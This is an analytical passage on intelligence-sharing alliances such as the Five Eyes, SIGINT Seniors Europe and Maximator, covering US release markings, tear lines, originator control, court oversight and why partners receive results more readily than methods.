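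Accounts of LUSTRE often say that French services gave the NSA more than 70 million metadata records in the month to 8 January 2013. However, an NSA chart for the same month attributes about 62 million French records to the type of device that coalition troops used to intercept mobile phones in Afghanistan. Most of the 70 million were therefore probably collected for the war there. In 2013 journalists mistook charts like this for evidence that the NSA was spying on the citizens of its allies. Two founders of The Intercept were among them, as the site later acknowledged.

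Collecting a lot of intelligence did not guarantee a state a place in a group either. Polish troops had one of the same interception devices and gathered about 71 million records in a month, more than the French devices did, but Poland joined neither the coalition nor Seniors Europe. The coalition apparently admitted only states that already belonged to the Seniors, so being in one group could matter more for joining another than what a state currently contributed.

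Countries have continued to form new groups around particular subjects. French military intelligence officials have attended meetings with the Five Eyes in Washington since 2017. In January 2020 the Five Eyes, France, Japan and South Korea began to exchange data on North Korea and on China's military, cyber and space activities. The three non-members received more access than before on those subjects, but less than the Five Eyes members had.

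### European groups without the NSA

Some groups are not centred on the NSA. In 1976 Denmark, Germany and Sweden formed an alliance, later named Maximator, to intercept and decipher diplomatic messages. The Netherlands joined in 1978 and France in 1985. The members turned down Norway, Spain and Italy, mainly because they thought those countries lacked the expertise. They exchanged enciphered messages and the algorithms of weakened cipher machines, but each had to work out for itself how to break the messages. A separate "Ring of Five", made up of Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany and the Netherlands, dealt with military communications, though its members also read each other's traffic.

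Membership of such a group does not oblige a state to treat all the other members alike. The Dutch intelligence oversight committee described how its country handles this in CTIVD's *The AIVD and MIVD weighting notes for the international cooperation* (2018). The two Dutch services, the civilian AIVD and the military MIVD, worked closely on signals intelligence with fewer than ten foreign services, and exchanged data that nobody had yet evaluated. Dutch law requires a written assessment of each partner on five criteria:

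- how firmly the service is anchored in a democracy;
- respect for human rights;
- professionalism and reliability;
- legal powers and capabilities;
- protection of data.

A partner that does badly on one of these criteria can still receive data if the national security interest is strong enough, though the Dutch are then supposed to add safeguards. The outer states therefore grade their partners too, but the committee found that Dutch practice fell short of the law. Of just over 40 AIVD assessments, which also covered European security services in a counterterrorism group, 24 lacked proper support on at least one point.

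### The groups in 2025 and 2026

Public documents on Seniors Europe end in 2014. A BND paper mentions a meeting that February for the leaders of a "core group" within Seniors Europe, so the fourteen members may themselves have been divided into grades. The paper doesn't name the countries in the core group.

*Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (DutchNews, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the heads of the AIVD and MIVD said they now decided case by case what to tell the United States and sometimes held things back. They also described a leading group of northern European services that exchange intelligence, including raw data. The group includes the Netherlands, Britain, Germany, the Scandinavian services, France and Poland. Such relationships used to be mostly one-to-one, but the war in Ukraine has made them more multilateral. The two directors named Poland,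 which is outside the Fourteen Eyes, but not Italy or Spain, which are members.

The European Union is also trying to build intelligence sharing among its members. Fakti's *European Spies Overcome Mistrust* (2025), citing Politico, reports that many member states appointed intelligence officials to their missions in Brussels in the year to November 2025. The EU also wants its own intelligence branch, but differing political allegiances have long made sharing across the bloc a sensitive subject (Höller, *The European Union wants its own intelligence branch*, 2025). A small group that can choose its members avoids much of this difficulty.

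None of this is a break with Washington. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes Britain as having separated one operational matter from its wider relationship with the United States, which continued. Lomas (2026), in *Europe's Spies*, judges that Britain's place in the Five Eyes is untouched and that every European signals agency still relies on the NSA to some extent. Professor Robert Dover, quoted in Haberler's *Avrupa, Beş Göz verisinin yüzde 85'i ABD kaynaklıyken istihbaratını güçlendiriyor* (2026), discusses the resulting gap in Europe's intelligence. The article gives an estimate that 85 per cent of Five Eyes data comes from the United States. Outsiders cannot check that number, but even if the true share were much lower, the new European groups would have a great deal to replace.

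## How a document is given its audience

Foreign officials can read an American intelligence report only if it is marked for release to their country, whatever group that country belongs to. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, sets the rules for these markings. In 2021 it made public a detailed version of the rules, the *Intelligence Community Markings System Register and Manual* (2016), though some details may have changed since.

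### From intercept to foreign reader

Suppose an American station records an enciphered message from a foreign warship, and NSA codebreakers decrypt it and learn that the ship will leave port on Tuesday to test a missile. An analyst writes a two-paragraph report. One paragraph gives the ship's plans, and the other explains which radio link carried the message and how the NSA decrypted it.

The analyst marks each paragraph separately, starting with the classification. "Secret" means that a leak could do serious damage to national security, and "top secret" that the damage could be exceptionally grave. Next comes SI, for special intelligence, which limits the paragraph to people whom an agency has formally admitted to material from intercepts. The remaining markings control who else may have it:

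| Marking | Who may have the material |
|---|---|
| NOFORN | No foreign government or citizen, unless the originator permits it |
| REL TO USA, GBR, NOR | The United States and the listed states, here Britain and Norway, which may keep a copy |
| REL TO USA, FVEY | All of the Five Eyes |
| DISPLAY ONLY | Officials of the listed states, who may look at it but not keep a copy |
| RELIDO | No foreigners yet, but a senior disclosure official may admit some without asking the originator |
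| ORCON | The original recipients and certain offices close to them; anyone else needs the originator's permission |

ORCON stands for "originator controlled" and can appear alongside NOFORN or REL TO. The NSA once had a code word for each partner, such as DIKTER for Norway and DYNAMO for Denmark, but REL TO gradually replaced them. It also replaced the "Eyes Only" marking, which by 2016 only the NSA could still use, under a waiver due to expire in October 2017.

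In the warship report, the paragraph on the ship's plans might be marked SECRET//SI//REL TO USA, FVEY, and the one on methods TOP SECRET//SI//NOFORN. The line at the top and bottom of the page has to follow the strictest markings in the text, so the whole report is marked TOP SECRET//SI//NOFORN. Because of the methods paragraph, the report can't be shared with Britain, even though the paragraph on the ship's plans could have been. ODNI therefore tells writers to avoid mixing restricted and unrestricted information in one paragraph, so that someone can later extract the part an ally may see.

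If the ship will pass close to Norway, which may not see either paragraph, the usual remedy is a tear line. This is a cleaned summary that people can detach from the report and share more widely. On paper, a reader could tear off the part below the line. ODNI's 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination* says that a tear line gives the substance of a report without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operational details. The tear line's facts and judgments must stay consistent with the original. The writer may also leave out counterintelligence, covert action, and anything that another government supplied under restrictions. Norway's version might say only that a warship will probably sail on Tuesday to test a missile, without revealing whether the source was an intercept, a satellite or a spy.

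Reports that contain threat information and carry the ORCON marking must include a tear line, apart from a few types such as National Intelligence Estimates. An American agency can request a tear line for other reports. The originator should normally answer within seven days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the United States or its people. The requester may suggest wording, but the originator has to approve it. The originator must give reasons for a refusal, and agency heads can take a dispute to the Director of National Intelligence. These procedures are for American agencies, so Norway would need one of them to ask on its behalf.

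The British and Americans had a similar rule in 1946. Under an appendix to their agreement, since declassified by the NSA, an official not cleared for intercepts could be sent a particular item if he urgently needed it. The message had to leave out names, times, positions and other details from the decrypted text, so that nobody could trace it back to an intercept. This made the item safer to pass on, but less useful to someone who had to find a ship. The appendix also told commanders to send reconnaissance where practicable before attacking a target known from an intercept, or to use another deception, so that the enemy would have a different explanation for the attack.

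Once the tear line exists, the head of the agency or one of its foreign disclosure officers must decide whether Norway may have it. Under ODNI's 2014 guidance on foreign release, *Application of Dissemination Controls*, a disclosure officer can re-mark a text after the originator has cleared it for a new recipient. The officer must do this before the text leaves the US government, and must keep a version with the original markings. The tear line is now marked SECRET//REL TO USA, NOR, FVEY.

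If nobody has chosen a foreign release marking, officials treat classified material created since 28 June 2010 as RELIDO if it carries no other restrictions on distribution, and nearly everything else as NOFORN. They also treat intelligence from a foreign government as NOFORN if it arrives without a release marking and nobody has cleared it for release. An American paper based on an unmarked British report could therefore be closed to British readers until someone corrected the marking.

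At the last step, delivery, American systems compare a document's markings with a reader's clearance, special authorisations and country. Under its 2015 directive, the NSA uses the same method to control what Five Eyes staff can see in its databases. A shared network that does not check each reader is harder to use when only some members may read a document. If all fourteen members of SIGINT Seniors Europe could open whatever someone posted on their network, the officer could not post the tear line there, because eight of them are not on its release list. The officer would have to send it to Norway through a separate channel.

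### Audiences as sets

The release rule is easy to state formally. Let A(x) be the set of states that may read document x. If an analyst writes a new text z from documents x and y, only states that may read both can receive it:

A(z) ⊆ A(x) ∩ A(y)

Suppose x is a report for the Five Eyes, and y is a report on the same fleet for the United States, Britain and Norway:

- A(x) = {US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand}
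- A(y) = {US, UK, Norway}
- A(x) ∩ A(y) = {US, UK}

Canada cannot have the combined text because it would learn what was in y, and Norway cannot have it because it would learn what was in x. ODNI's marking rules also exclude both countries. When the lists in a document differ, the overall marking keeps only the countries that appear on every list, so this text would be marked REL TO USA, GBR. If no foreign country appears on every list, the document is marked NOFORN.

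An audience of only the United States and Britain does not match the Five, Nine or Fourteen Eyes. If the United States is always included, each of the other thirteen states can be in or out, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 possible audiences, including the three named circles. If analysts wrote only for those circles, no other audience could arise, because each larger circle contains the smaller ones, so the overlap of any two is the smaller one. The other audiences come from separate deals, such as the one with Norway in this example. A marking that lists states can specify any of them, but a system limited to the names of the circles would have to exclude a state that should have access or include one that should not.

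Computer scientists call this kind of structure a lattice. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) gives every piece of information a security class and lets it flow only to classes that are at least as strict. Any two classes must have a least strict class that satisfies both, and anything derived from the two belongs in that class. When the classes are audiences, a stricter class is a smaller set of readers, and the least strict class that satisfies two audiences is their intersection.

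David Bell and Leonard LaPadula (1973) had already set out rules for reading and writing files in *Secure Computer Systems*, written for the US Air Force. In their model, a user can read a file only if the user's clearance covers its level and all its categories. A program that has read secret material cannot write to a less secret file, because it might copy the secrets there, by mistake or because someone has tampered with it. Information can therefore move towards stricter labels but not back.

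A full American marking combines several such rules. Suppose the Five Eyes report also used satellite images, which carry the marking TK, and the report shared with Norway was originator controlled:

| Part of the marking | Five Eyes report | Report shared with Norway | Combined text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Top secret | Secret | Top secret (the higher level) |
| Special controls | SI, TK | SI | SI, TK (all that appear in either) |
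| Foreign release | USA, FVEY | USA, GBR, NOR | USA, GBR (only those common to both) |
| Originator control | No | Yes | Yes (if either has it) |

Each part of the combined marking is at least as strict as in either source, so adding a source can remove states from the audience but cannot add any. Suppose Norway may read 90 per cent of the reports on some subject, and each report's list of permitted states is independent of the others. Norway could then read 90 per cent of assessments based on one report, but only about 35 per cent of those based on ten (0.9¹⁰). In practice, reports on one subject tend to go to the same partners, so the audience probably shrinks more slowly. But the assessments that draw on the most evidence will still tend to be the hardest to share.

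Under ODNI's rules on "compilation", facts that are harmless separately may need a higher classification or tighter controls if together they reveal a connection. The set formula therefore gives the largest audience a combined text could have, and the right audience may be smaller.

A text can reach more readers only if a person decides that it should, and tear lines and disclosure officers exist for this purpose. Later versions of Bell and LaPadula's model similarly allow "trusted" programs to write to less secret files. Restrictions carry over routinely from source to source, but each release takes somebody's time, so a busy agency will probably share less than its rules allow.

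### Originator control

All these rules depend on recipients not passing the material on, as originator control requires. Washington and London wrote an early and detailed version for military information, which appears in the U.S. State Department's *Documents Relating to the Exchange of Classified Military Information*, a set of papers mostly from January 1950. Neither government could disclose the other's information to a third nation without the other's consent, but each could give its own to any country. Sharing American information with Britain did not make it joint property. A joint board had to agree unanimously before either government could release information the two had produced together, except in some categories cleared in advance.

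This was awkward for Britain, because the agreement counted each Commonwealth state as a separate nation. Britain would have needed American consent every time it wanted to pass something on. The two governments therefore made exceptions.

Canada had the widest access to American information. Britain could share such information with Canada without asking, unless it concerned the defence of the Western Hemisphere. But Britain could pass on documents written wholly in the United States only in exceptional circumstances. So a British officer could usually tell a Canadian what an American paper contained but not hand over the paper itself.

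Washington consented in advance, one project at a time, to Britain sharing American information with Australia, New Zealand, South Africa, India, Pakistan and Ceylon. A project could be a tank, a radar system, a training programme or an intelligence study. If it involved strategic planning or research, the two governments had to agree which countries could receive the information. For intelligence, training and finished equipment, they only had to agree that the project was releasable. Britain could then choose the Commonwealth recipients, but had to weigh each country's need to know, its possible contribution to the common defence and its standard of security. Britain also had to tell the recipient that the United States had agreed, and regularly send Washington a list of the American documents it had released. Either government could withdraw particular items from a project at any time.

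The United States kept some originator control under these exceptions. It gave up its veto over each document, but still chose the projects and could check afterwards what Britain had done.

American agencies also apply originator control among themselves. According to the CIA's *Use of Dissemination and Extraction of Information Controlled by Originator (ORCON) Marking*, the ORCON marking came from a directive that took effect on 5 October 1975. The marking caused "special concern" from then on, and its full impact became clear only once it was in use. ODNI's 2012 rules on originator control, in *Application of Dissemination Controls*, are meant to limit the damage. Agencies must decide case by case whether to use the marking, and may not use it if other markings would protect the material well enough. They should also approve likely further recipients in advance, much as Washington did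 for the Commonwealth.

If someone outside the approved group needs the material, the holder must ask the originator, who should review the request within three days and generally decide within seven. Urgent requests get an answer within 24 hours. The originator must give written reasons for a refusal, and the requesting agency can ultimately appeal to the Director of National Intelligence. Sovereign states have no such official to appeal to, so if the United States refuses to let Norway pass something to Poland, Norway can only ask again or break the rule.

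The 2012 guidance also requires recipients to get the originator's permission before they take investigative, operational or legal action based on the material they hold. An agency might therefore have evidence of a crime and be unable to use it if the originator refuses.

### Courts and overseers

Critics object that originator control keeps shared intelligence from the people who are supposed to check the agencies. If a court or parliamentary committee counts as an outsider, a foreign supplier can decide what that court or committee sees. An agency could even prefer to get sensitive material from abroad because its own overseers would then have trouble examining it.

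British judges faced this problem in the case of Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain and whom the United States held at Guantánamo Bay. Mohamed said interrogators had tortured him, and he asked the High Court in London for British documents for his defence before an American military tribunal. In 2008 the judges wrote seven short paragraphs summarising what American agencies had told Britain about his treatment. They left these out of the published judgment at the request of the Foreign Secretary, David Miliband, who argued that publication would break originator control and could lead the United States to share less. The judges accepted this argument at first but changed their minds in October 2009.

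The Court of Appeal ordered publication in February 2010. It gave originator control great weight but did not treat it as a binding rule of law. By then an American court had published findings about Mohamed's treatment, so little in the paragraphs was still secret. The judgment therefore shows that a British court could override the supplier's wishes, but not that it would have done so if the information had still been secret. Parliament then changed the law in the agencies' favour. The Justice and Security Act 2013 stopped courts from ordering the disclosure of sensitive intelligence in cases of this type, and allowed judges in other civil cases to consider such material in closed hearings.

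The agencies reply that a supplier who cannot control its secrets will stop sharing them, which will make the public less safe. Germany's Constitutional Court accepted a version of this argument in October 2016. A parliamentary inquiry wanted the list of search terms that the NSA had given the BND for its interception, and the government refused because the United States had not consented. The court ruled for the government, reasoning that disclosure against American wishes could seriously harm the cooperation on which German security partly depended.

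This reply is a good reason not to publish a partner's secrets, and perhaps not to give them to a large committee of politicians, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a small, cleared body that meets in private. The same German court drew roughly this distinction in May 2020, when it ruled on a challenge by journalists and others to the law on the BND's foreign surveillance. It found the law unconstitutional and required independent oversight of the surveillance, including cooperation with foreign services. It also held that originator control, which the Germans call the "third party rule", must not obstruct that oversight. The court wanted Germany to design its oversight bodies and its agreements with partners so that the overseers would no longer count as third parties.

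In the set model, the court's answer was to include the overseers in the audience from the start. Germany created an Independent Control Council, which began work in 2022. The United States does this in a more limited way. Under the ORCON-USGOV marking, a variant of ORCON, finished analysis, but not raw intelligence, is approved in advance for the intelligence committees of Congress.

A foreign supplier can still respond by sending less, or by ordering a partner at short notice to stop sharing something. The agencies' warning is hard to test, because a partner that receives less may never learn what it has missed. But if a state insists on access for its overseers before it accepts the material, it at least won't have to break a promise later.

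## Why results are shared more widely than methods

In the warship example, all of the Five Eyes could read the paragraph on the ship's plans, but no foreigner could read the one on how the NSA decrypted the message. Signals agencies make this division in much of what they share. A report loses most of its value once the ship has sailed, but a technique for breaking the ship's cipher also works on later messages and on similar ciphers. A partner that learns the technique also learns how a cipher fails, so it can repair its own ciphers, which the NSA may have been reading.

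GCHQ applies the same division to its own staff. A leaked GCHQ presentation covers BULLRUN, a code name for work on breaking internet encryption. Only codebreakers and the people who support them needed the technical details. Many more staff needed to know that the agencies could read certain encrypted traffic, though GCHQ's customers in Britain were not to have any BULLRUN material. According to the presentation, such capabilities are costly, take a long time to develop, and may be impossible to regain once lost, and a target who knows what the agencies can read can avoid using it without knowing how they read it. Even a report can therefore reveal a capability, because a reader who recognises the contents of an enciphered message learns that somebody broke the cipher.

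### No more than the partner can already do

An early American proposal tied technical help to what a partner could already do. It appears in the May 1954 papers of the board that then governed American signals intelligence (USCIB, 1954). The board was preparing for talks with Britain about relations with several other countries, whose names are redacted, and the NSA and the CIA disagreed about what to offer those countries.

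The CIA wanted to give these countries money, equipment and information from other sources in exchange for their intercepts, and to release only a minimum of technical information when the board thought it necessary. The NSA argued that the more skilled countries would not accept this for long. It proposed that the board choose between two arrangements for each country. The United States could trade money, equipment and rudimentary technical information for the country's material, or it could collaborate with the country on selected problems, up to the level of skill the country had already shown.

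The NSA gave the example of a "Nation X" that has broken a major Soviet military cipher system and hands over full details. The NSA would supply any technical material that added to Nation X's work on that system. It would not normally help with a second Soviet system that Nation X had not shown it could break. But it would explain a system of equal or lower grade that Nation X had not solved if doing so would materially improve Nation X's work on the major one.

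The NSA reasoned that American secrets "are not truly secrets" if other countries can produce the same intelligence by themselves. A partner that can already read a cipher system can work faster with American help, but it gains no new capability. Limiting help to such cases also gives partners a reason to reveal what they can read. Some had already demonstrated their codebreaking successes to the British to support requests for technical help.

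### The NSA debate of 1989

Thirty-five years later, NSA staff were still arguing about how much to teach third parties. *Third Party Nations*, an article in the agency's classified journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, presents the argument as a dialogue between a "conservative", who opposes loosening the limits on help, and a "liberal", who favours it. The NSA released the article in 2007 with many cuts, including the author's name.

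NSA's *Declassification Initiatives*, an index of released articles, dates the article to winter 1989, and the volume number suggests the winter that began in 1988. The contents fit that date, because the conservative refers to a "current" crisis among Texas banks and savings and loan associations. He also refers to the Soviet Union as a country that still existed, with forces in it that wanted less military confrontation with the United States.

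The debate begins with whether American help speeds up a partner's own code-making. The conservative accepts that knowledge of codes will spread anyway, but argues that technical help will make third parties' security improve faster. Many third parties are also targets, the conservative points out, and codebreakers succeed only if they stay ahead of their targets' security. The liberal replies that codes are improving faster than ever worldwide. Researchers publish advanced techniques, and anyone can buy good cipher equipment cheaply. In the liberal's view, gradually widening a few exchanges could hardly change the pace.

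The conservative answers that there is usually a wide gap between what people have published and what anyone actually uses, and that American help narrows it, even if the partner could in theory have managed alone. The liberal considers this worry about public information excessive and "sometimes paranoid", and thinks rules written just after the Second World War no longer suit partners that have become far more capable.

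The conservative makes the stronger argument in this exchange. Suppose a partner would start using a technique in 1999 without help, but in 1991 with it. By helping, the NSA could then lose eight years of access to that partner's messages. Publication shortens this period only if the partner acts on what it reads, and with American advice it would know which of the many published ideas are worth the effort. But the conservative never says how long the gap usually lasts, so the argument shows that helping leads to some loss of access, but not that the loss is large.

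Later events partly support both speakers. Strong encryption did spread, and by the time of the BULLRUN presentation it protected webmail, online chat and internet calls. But the NSA had spent a decade learning to break widely used systems, and its methods were valuable because others did not know them. Guarding a technique that is already published and in use achieves little, but that is no reason to share techniques that are still secret.

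### Promises, allies and growing demands

The debaters in *Third Party Nations* then ask whether partners keep to security conditions. The conservative concedes that a formal exchange gives the NSA some control over what a partner passes on, but doubts that this justifies the risk to the extra material the partner will then hold. The liberal says that third parties have repeatedly adopted tighter rules when the NSA required them and, as far as anyone can tell, obeyed them. Their apparent compliance is weak evidence, because a state that broke the rules would try to hide it. The conservative replies that nations have only interests, and that it is naive to expect them to keep promises that no longer suit them.

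But a partner may have reason to keep its promises, since a state caught passing on American secrets could stop receiving them. That risk protects reports fairly well, because the partner wants next week's report too, but it protects techniques less well, because a partner that has learned one needs the supplier less. The conservative's distrust is therefore a stronger argument for withholding methods than for withholding results.

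A partner can also lose secrets without breaking any promise. In the 1960s West Germany's BND was one of the NSA's most valuable third-party sources, according to the NSA's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, but the NSA limited the relationship, mainly because of the BND's poor security. In 1961 investigators exposed Heinz Felfe, a rising BND officer who had worked for the Soviet KGB since the early 1950s and had given it thousands of documents. Felfe worked in counterintelligence rather than signals, but his access was so wide that little in the BND was safe.

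The speakers also disagree about how capable third parties already are. The conservative says that breaking one target's codes does not show a general ability to break similar ones, and that American success often comes less from superior skill than from collecting all over the world, which no third party can afford. The liberal answers that third parties are closing this gap by working together. This was partly true, since the European alliance Maximator had five members by then, though each member still had to work out for itself how to break the messages.

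The liberal next argues that the United States should welcome stronger codebreaking by friendly states, especially as its own relative power declines. The conservative replies that today's ally may not always be one, and that the United States had already given others the means to overtake it in other technologies and was struggling to catch up. Later in the debate, the conservative warns that in the next century the United States may well compete with Japan, China or even India. China did become a rival, while Japan is a third party and India joined the NSA's Pacific group in 2008. The conservative could not have known which states would become rivals, but the argument holds anyway, because a state that turns hostile keeps the techniques it has learned even after the NSA stops sending it reports.

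The last major dispute is about whether to use technical help as a bargaining chip in wider diplomacy. The conservative accepts that a modest amount of help can occasionally smooth relations, but says that it usually leads to demands for more, and that a small agreement can become a significant transfer of technology within about five years. The liberal replies that third parties already know what the NSA gives to others, and that refusing to use such help for wider American aims is "cryptologic parochialism".

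Some later evidence of this pressure comes from a leaked NSA extract, *SIGINT Relationship Between the US and Israel*, which called balancing the two sides' needs a constant challenge and said that the exchange had arguably tilted heavily towards Israel's security concerns. But the conservative also puts part of the blame on the NSA's own negotiators, some of whom thought an exchange could stay healthy only if the partner's abilities grew every year. If so, the agency could slow the growth by setting limits in advance and refusing requests that exceed them.

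The liberal's best argument is that the NSA needed partners because its targets were growing in number and difficulty much faster than its resources. Meals made a similar case in 2003, telling NSA staff that if a partner could do a job the agency was doing itself, they should check the offer and accept it if it was sound. This is a reason to cooperate with third parties, but it doesn't follow that the NSA must teach them its best techniques.

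The article takes no side and predicts that most readers will keep the views they started with, but it recommends that outsiders audit the cost of each exchange. An exchange can cost more than doing the same work in America once the NSA has paid for negotiators and administrators and sent its own material in return.

### Giving the answer without the technique

The NSA often helps a partner while protecting its own methods by supplying equipment, training or a service. An official in its foreign affairs directorate explained in SIDtoday's *What Are We After with Our Third Party Relationships?* (2009) that partners generally want American technology and global reach. In return for what they offer, the NSA gives them "technical solutions", such as hardware and software, or access to related technology.

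According to an NSA paper on Saudi Arabia (2013), the radio reconnaissance department of the Saudi defence ministry asked for better signals analysis equipment, decryption capabilities and advanced training. The NSA could meet many of these requests but refused some because they would put sensitive parts of its work at risk. The paper does not specify which ones. The Saudi interior ministry, a separate partner, received a "sensitive decryption service" against terrorist targets that interested both sides. Presumably the Saudis sent the NSA encrypted messages and got back readable text, but not the method used to decrypt them.

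If the NSA decrypts messages that a partner submits, it can see what the partner is interested in, refuse particular requests and stop whenever it likes. But the partner learns which ciphers the NSA can break. It could also submit a message encrypted with one of its own ciphers to find out whether that cipher is safe. Limiting the service to agreed targets makes such a test harder, though probably not impossible.

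Turkey received more kinds of help. An NSA paper on Turkey (2013) lists collection equipment, cipher equipment, training and intelligence reports, with some of the reports in tear-line form. According to another copy of the paper, the NSA also decrypted internet traffic that the Turks had collected. The agency described Turkey as both a partner and an intelligence target, and considered this when deciding which technologies to share.

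The NSA sometimes offered a partner only part of a product. The Intercept (2014) reports that in January 2012 American officials proposed giving Turkey two systems that could analyse intercepted conversations in real time and identify speakers from stored voice samples. In exchange, Turkey would supply voice samples of Kurdish activists. The NSA saw little risk in providing the systems but was not comfortable including automatic keyword search, one of their most powerful functions.

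Sharing results but not methods protects the supplier's secrets, but gives it little control over what the partner does with the results. In December 2011 an American drone detected a group of people near the Turkish-Iraqi border, and American analysts alerted the Turks. Turkish jets bombed the group, apparently believing that they were Kurdish fighters. The people were smugglers, and about 34 died. A supplier that worries about how partners will use its help therefore has to be careful about sharing results as well as methods.

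### A rule for any shared technology

A supplier can share something more widely if the recipient could do little with it once the supplier stopped helping. Its current usefulness matters less than whether it lets the recipient produce more results alone or defend itself against the supplier.

| What the supplier gives | Example | What the recipient keeps if help stops |
|---|---|---|
| A report | A tear line for Turkey on Kurdish fighters | Facts that soon go out of date |
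| A service | Decryption of traffic that Turkey collected | The decrypted messages, and the knowledge that someone could read them |
| Equipment | A direction-finding system near Riyadh | The machine, for as long as it works |
| Training | Lessons for Turkish signals staff | Skills that the staff can teach to others |
| A technique | A way of breaking a type of cipher | The ability to read more messages and to build better ciphers |

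Equipment is safer to share if it needs the supplier's support. The system the NSA installed near Riyadh in September 2012 replaced an older sensor that had long been out of action. A machine that the Saudis could have copied and repaired themselves would have made them more independent.

Suppliers do sometimes share methods. A supplier loses little by explaining a method to a partner that already uses it, as the NSA argued in 1954. It may also risk sharing a method if the partner offers enough in return. The official interviewed in SIDtoday said the NSA might share advanced techniques with a proven partner that was willing to do something politically risky. The same official warned that trust takes years to build but can disappear very quickly, and the partner would still have the technique afterwards.

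The rule also assumes that the recipient cannot work out the method from the results. A partner with thousands of enciphered messages and their decrypted versions may learn how the cipher works by comparing them. Shared AI models have a similar weakness. A supplier of decrypted messages can reduce the risk by limiting how many it decrypts, but that makes the service less useful to the partner.

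## Why partners accept less than the core receives

Most of the NSA's third parties receive far less than the Five Eyes do, yet many have cooperated with the agency for decades. The NSA's internal papers on its partners, mostly from April 2013, help explain why. Each lists what the agency gave a partner and what it got back, and the two were rarely the same kind of thing.

| Partner | What the NSA gave | What the partner gave |
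|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Raw intercept and reports on shared targets; technical advice; equipment on loan | Intercepts from China, the South Pacific, Pakistan, India, Iran and Antarctica; diplomatic messages of Japan, North Korea, Vietnam and South American states |
| Norway | Daily reports on terrorism; daily support for troops in Afghanistan; codebreaking expertise on shared topics | Analysis of Afghan targets; reports on Russian civil targets, especially energy policy |
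| Sweden | Equipment and training; searches at NSA collection sites for terms that Sweden supplied; membership of multinational groups | Intelligence on Russia, the Baltic and the Middle East; intercepted electronic signals; access for special collection projects |
| Germany | Hardware and software, at German expense; expertise; intelligence reports | Satellite intercepts on drugs, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction; translation from Igbo, a Nigerian language |

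New Zealand's signals agency, the GCSB, is perhaps the smallest in the Five Eyes, but the NSA valued it for access that the United States could not get otherwise, according to an NSA memo quoted by The Intercept (2015). The GCSB was spying on about 20 nations and territories and passing the intercepts to the NSA, according to another Intercept report (2015).

Sweden's signals agency, the FRA, had cooperated with the Americans and British since 1954. At first GCHQ led the exchange on communications and the NSA led on electronic signals such as radar, but in 2004 the three agencies replaced this with separate bilateral arrangements. An NSA (2013) paper described the FRA as extremely competent and trusted. No foreigner was allowed to read the paper, so the praise was not meant to please the Swedes. SVT, the Swedish public broadcaster, reported that the FRA had also let the Americans use what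 it collected from cables since 2011.

According to an NSA paper (2013), the Norwegian service had received a fourfold budget increase, worth about $100 million, and the NSA was ready to advise it on five years of technology investment. Such advice helps a small service avoid expensive mistakes, but it also gives the NSA some influence over what its partner will be able to collect.

### Turkey's 5,000 fixes and New Zealand's 99 reports

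The papers mostly describe what each side supplied without measuring it. Turkey is an exception. The NSA counted the fixes (transmitter locations) that each side got from CROSSHAIR, a direction-finding programme. Bearings from one site that the NSA shared with Turkey contributed to about 400,000 fixes a year for the Five Eyes, while the Turks received about 5,000 from their regional use of the network. The NSA described this as an 80 to 1 ratio in the Five Eyes' favour.

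The ratio compares quantities and may be a poor measure of value. Turkey mainly wanted to locate transmitters in its own region and would have had little use for a fix on a ship in the Pacific. A fix normally needs bearings from more than one site, so the shared site would have produced few or no fixes without other countries' help.

The count also omits help that probably mattered more to Turkey. The NSA supplied the mobile phone locations of some leaders of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group fighting the Turkish state. It updated the locations every six hours, and hourly during one operation in October 2005. According to a document published by The Intercept, NSA location data and voice recordings had led to the death or capture of dozens of PKK members in a year.

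New Zealand, by contrast, receives far more intelligence than it provides. *Intelligence and Security in a Free Society* (Cullen and Reddy, 2016), the report of an official review, found that the GCSB got access to 99 foreign reports for every one it made available to its partners. The New Zealand Security Intelligence Service, which relies mainly on human sources, received 170 for each one it provided. About half of the security leads it investigated came from abroad, and it could not have discovered most of those by itself. The GCSB had around 330 staff and spent about NZ$87 million in 2014–15, and the reviewers thought a self-reliant intelligence system would be extremely expensive for a country of New Zealand's size. The GCSB's director later cited the 99 reports as evidence that the country benefits from the Five Eyes, in a public talk published as *The role of Government in protecting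 New Zealand's important information*.

But a count of reports understates what New Zealand gives, because much of its contribution is raw intercept that others turn into reports. The NSA recognised this problem when it charted its partners' work in *Foreign Partner Contributions, January 2003* (2006), and counted the partners' own production separately from collection that American analysts eventually reported.

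The count may also overstate what New Zealand gains. Access to 99 reports does not mean that anyone in Wellington needed them, and Cullen and Reddy acknowledged that not all intelligence is useful to a government. Keith Locke, a former Green member of parliament, argued in *Hard to spy gains from Five Eyes* (2016) that the review had left several questions unanswered. A better measure would be how often a foreign report changed a decision, but neither the review nor the director gave that figure.

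### What a small partner can trade

A small state can offer a large one its location, its languages and its knowledge of a region. The NSA official whom SIDtoday interviewed in 2009 said that partners, with rare exceptions, knew their own regions better than the Americans did and greatly extended the agency's language abilities. But these assets are valuable only while the NSA wants them. Formal relationships take considerable resources, so for short-term needs the NSA might instead work through the CIA's station chief in a country. Except in a crisis, cooperation could advance only where the two countries' intelligence needs overlapped.

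Robson (2015), in *Trading Secrets*, a study of Canada's place in the Five Eyes, explains such exchanges with David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. According to the theory, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them produces everything more efficiently. Suppose a large agency and a small one take these times to write a report:

| Agency | Report on the Arctic | Report on the Middle East |
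|---|---|---|
| Large | 2 days | 1 day |
| Small | 3 days | 6 days |

The large agency is faster at both. But if they swap one report for one report, the large agency gets an Arctic report for one day's work instead of two, and the small agency gets a Middle East report for three days' work instead of six. Robson gives the general condition as

a₁/a₂ ≤ p₁/p₂ ≤ a₁*/a₂*

Here a₁ and a₂ are the home country's costs of producing the two goods, the starred terms are the foreign country's costs, and p₁ and p₂ are the prices. If the small agency is the home country and the Arctic report is the first good, the inequality becomes 3/6 ≤ 1/1 ≤ 2/1. Neither side is worse off if one Arctic report is traded for anywhere from half a Middle East report to two.

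Canada had an advantage of this kind, because its geography let it hear radio signals that Britain could not. But it also gave up some of its freedom to decide what to listen to, which the formula doesn't include. Robson writes that Canada has historically chosen its targets according to American and British policies.

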